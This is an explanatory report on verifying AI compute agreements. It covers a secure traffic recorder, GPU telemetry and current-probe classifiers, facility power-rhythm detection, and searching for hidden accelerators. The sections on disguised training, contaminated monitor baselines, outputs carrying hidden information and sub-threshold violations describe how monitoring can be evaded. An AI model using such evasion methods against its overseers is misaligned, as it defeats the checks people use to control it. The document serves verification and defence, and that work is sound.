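An operator that trains a secret model usually wants to get the model or its outputs out of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues propose a traffic recorder, the Secure Gateway Device, that is meant to make this infeasible. It sits on the frontend network, between the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic and the internal network that carries it to the servers. Every link to the outside has to pass through such a device, and a large site would need many.

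The device handles each packet of outgoing data as follows:

1. It overwrites parts of the packet's header that the sender could otherwise choose freely, such as certain identification numbers, so that they can't carry a hidden message.
2. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the timing can't carry a message either.
3. It hashes the payload, which is the content of the packet without the header, and sends only the hash to the verifier. Both sides can note the time.
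4. The operator stores the payload for as long as the agreement requires.

Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes and challenges the operator to produce the data behind them. The data goes to a secure facility, which checks it against the hashes and replays the declared work to see whether it gives the same output. The verifier learns the outcome without seeing the data. If the data centre encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted version and the operator keeps the session keys so the facility can decrypt the data.

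The operator would have to store a lot of data. Services that send answers one token at a time wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each would send out 80 gigabytes a second, or nearly seven petabytes a day. The formatting is highly repetitive, so most of the data should compress well, and Cankaya and colleagues expect storage to be a negligible part of a data centre's costs.

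### How the device avoids a jointly trusted processor

In most designs, both sides have to trust the chip that does the checking. Cankaya and colleagues instead let each side supply some of the components and watch the output of the others through passive optical splitters. These splitters divide the light in a fibre into two identical copies, and they contain no processor or software that anyone could corrupt.

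The verifier relies on the hash processor, but the operator worries that this processor might send secrets along with the hashes. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator has the original data, so it can recompute each hash and confirm that nothing else was sent. Optical isolators prevent the operator from using its end of the splitter to interfere with the signal.

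The hash processor could still signal through the timing of its messages, so the hashes pass through a component that the operator controls and that releases them at regular intervals. The operator might use this component to alter the hashes, so the verifier uses another splitter to let its hash processor compare the hashes that come out with the ones it sent.

The new header values have to be random, but either side could hide a message in values it chose alone, so the two sides generate them together. Each commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them with XOR. If the operator's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side picks at random, the other can't control the result. Both can then check through their splitters that the device used the agreed values.

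### What the recorder depends on

The Secure Gateway Device exists as a specification and a small Python simulation, which processed about 39 megabits a second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. Other groups have built hardware that rewrites packet headers at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

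The design also assumes that information can't leave any other way. The device doesn't ensure this, so someone has to keep the building under physical surveillance to make sure nobody adds an unrecorded cable or transmitter. Some information could also be hidden in the models' outputs, because a replay has to tolerate small differences in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest remaining gap. Making inference exactly repeatable would shrink it, which is a second reason to work on deterministic kernels.

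The recorder doesn't prevent secret work inside the building, and some results are too small to block. A month of experiments might end in a one-word answer about which training method works best. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend combining the recorder with checks on how much computation the cluster is doing.

### Recognising training on real GPUs

Several teams have tried to identify what kind of work a chip is doing, but not how much. Training differs physically from inference because each step includes a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then an update to the weights. The update is limited by memory speed, so the chip briefly draws less power.

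Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for these differences in the routine measurements that every recent NVIDIA GPU provides, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They sampled nine of these measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to servers with eight B200s. The runs included training, inference, simulations, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, to separate training from everything else.

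The classifier was 98.2% accurate on runs that were not in its training data. It detected 98.9% of AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. It did at least as well on GPU models missing from its training data, provided the data covered a variety of other GPU models. A regulator could therefore develop one classifier and use it at many sites.

A false-alarm rate of 3% is still high for a large cluster. If one in 100 periods examined contained training, about three in four alarms would be false. Watching for longer might not help much, because a legitimate program that resembles training would probably set off the alarm every time it ran.

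Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured current from outside the chip, so they didn't have to rely on the chip's own reports. They clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 GPU and made five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second. Their 930 recordings of undisguised work covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. A random forest sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The errors include both false alarms and missed training.

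These classifiers learn from examples of training, so they may miss a kind of training that nobody thought to include. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead uses examples of the declared work. The verifier records the GPU's current during that work, and software then flags anything that looks different. Kimpson tested this on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, after a median of three seconds.

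The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for nearly all of that time. It answered queries for less than half an hour, which is too short to establish how often false alarms would occur in normal use. Even one alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour across a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. In Kimpson's tests, harmless non-AI programs set off the monitor almost continuously.

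The method depends heavily on the recordings it learns from. After learning from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. If a declared activity was missing from the recordings, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which made the mistake obvious. But some errors in the recordings, or deliberate contamination by the operator, kept it from raising an alarm while AI training was running. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known training runs.

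### Detecting the rhythm of a whole cluster

A large training run also affects the power draw of the building. About once a second, the accelerators calculate together and then exchange gradients, so their combined power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues tracked this rhythm with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a signal as its frequency drifts. The building's power meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

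The detection rate of at least 96% reported for these simulations applies to five-minute windows with a 1% false-alarm rate. There are 288 such windows in a day, so an innocent facility would set off about three alarms daily. To reduce this, Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from successive windows. For each one, they find p, roughly the share of training-free windows that would look at least as suspicious, and multiply a running total by

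e = 1 / (2√p)

A window in the most suspicious 1% multiplies the total by five, while a completely unremarkable one halves it. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, which would take five consecutive windows at the 1% level. In 2,000 simulated days without training, this test raised three false alarms.

These results are less certain than the GPU measurements because all the data is simulated. The simulation of training is based on published measurements, but the team devised the simulation of inference themselves and had no facility data to compare it with. Some legitimate work, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, also has a regular rhythm, and the method can't distinguish it from training.

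### When the operator disguises the work

All four studies also tested attempts to make training look like something else. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. The classifier detected every run that used a disguise it had been trained on. Unseen disguises were harder to detect, and the detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% when the attacker had been able to study the classifier. When disguised training ran on several GPUs, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, and frontier training always uses many GPUs.

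| Study | Data | Undisguised training | False alarms | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Measured: telemetry from nine GPU models | 98.9% detected | 3.06% of other work | 43% to 87% in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Measured: current of one H200 | 97% accuracy over three types of work | Included in the 3% of errors | At least 99% for three disguises; 48% to 88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra test |
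| Kimpson | Measured: current of one H200 | At least 99.9% of windows flagged | One in 8.8 hours, mostly idle | At least 99.9% of windows flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated: power of a whole facility | At least 96% of five-minute windows | 1% of windows | 87% of the hardest runs caught within a day, with 0.1% false alarms per run |

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. The most effective disguise in the facility simulations needed 93% more computation to train a small model to the same standard. This overhead might deter an operator from hiding a frontier run, which is already expensive. But the researchers devised both the disguises and the detectors, and a state with a team of specialists might find more efficient disguises. Kimpson's monitor, which has the best figures in the table, was not tested against an opponent who adjusted the disguise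 in response to it.

### Sensors compared with guarantee processors

An inspector could attach a current probe to an existing server without the chip maker's help, while integrated guarantee processors would take years to replace older hardware. The probe would still need protection from tampering, and probably a regular human presence on site. Telemetry is even easier to collect, but Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and secure boot for the monitoring software, so it would depend on the chip maker.

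Sensors also provide much less information than a guarantee processor's signed records. Evidence that a GPU was probably training is useful if a treaty bans all training at a site, but much less so if the treaty permits training below a limit, because the verifier then has to distinguish legal runs from illegal ones.

Sensors could also leak secrets. Other researchers have used physical measurements of GPUs to work out a model's structure and even reconstruct users' text, so an operator might object to a very fast probe. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector worked nearly as well with 256 times fewer samples, about 39,000 a second. A slower probe would probably leak less, but someone would have to test this before an operator agreed to use one.

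### Why several kinds of evidence are better than one

Falsifying a FLOP log doesn't change how much electricity an operator uses, and an operator that disguises its power draw still has to get the results past the traffic recorder. Disguises that slow training also add accelerator-hours that the compute accounts can't explain. The operator has to keep the logs, power readings, traffic records and compute accounts consistent for months, and one discrepancy may be enough to prompt an inspection.

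Suppose each of three methods has a 30% chance of missing a violation. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But if all three rely on the same firmware, an attacker who compromises it could defeat them together, and the extra methods would add almost nothing. A verifier should therefore combine evidence from different sources, such as a meter on the power cable, a recorder at the boundary and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of verification to be largely independent for this reason.

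### Accelerators that the verifier doesn't know about

None of these methods covers hardware missing from the verifier's list. An operator could account for every hour of its 10,000 registered accelerators while training a secret model on another 10,000 in a different city.

Extra machines are easier to find in a known building than at a separate site. In a known building, inspectors can count racks, trace cables and compare the total electricity use with the sum of the individual meters. They would have to locate a separate site first. Ten thousand B200s would draw up to 12 megawatts for the chips alone, but many factories use that much electricity, so power consumption is only a clue. The chips could also be spread across many smaller sites.

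Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting registered chips to confirm that they are still at the locations their owners declared, and supplementing these inspections with satellite images and intelligence. Whistleblowers might be particularly useful, since a large AI project involves hundreds of people, and workers at other companies in the supply chain may also know about a secret data centre.

Adding more sensors to known clusters doesn't compensate for a weak search for hidden ones, because a cheating operator will choose whichever route is less likely to be detected. It could also combine the two, using a little unexplained time at its declared sites and a small hidden cluster, each below the detection threshold. Baker and colleagues would halve the thresholds so that two violations just below them couldn't add up to a large one. As chips and algorithms improve, a hidden site will need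 fewer accelerators to train the same model, which will make it harder to find.
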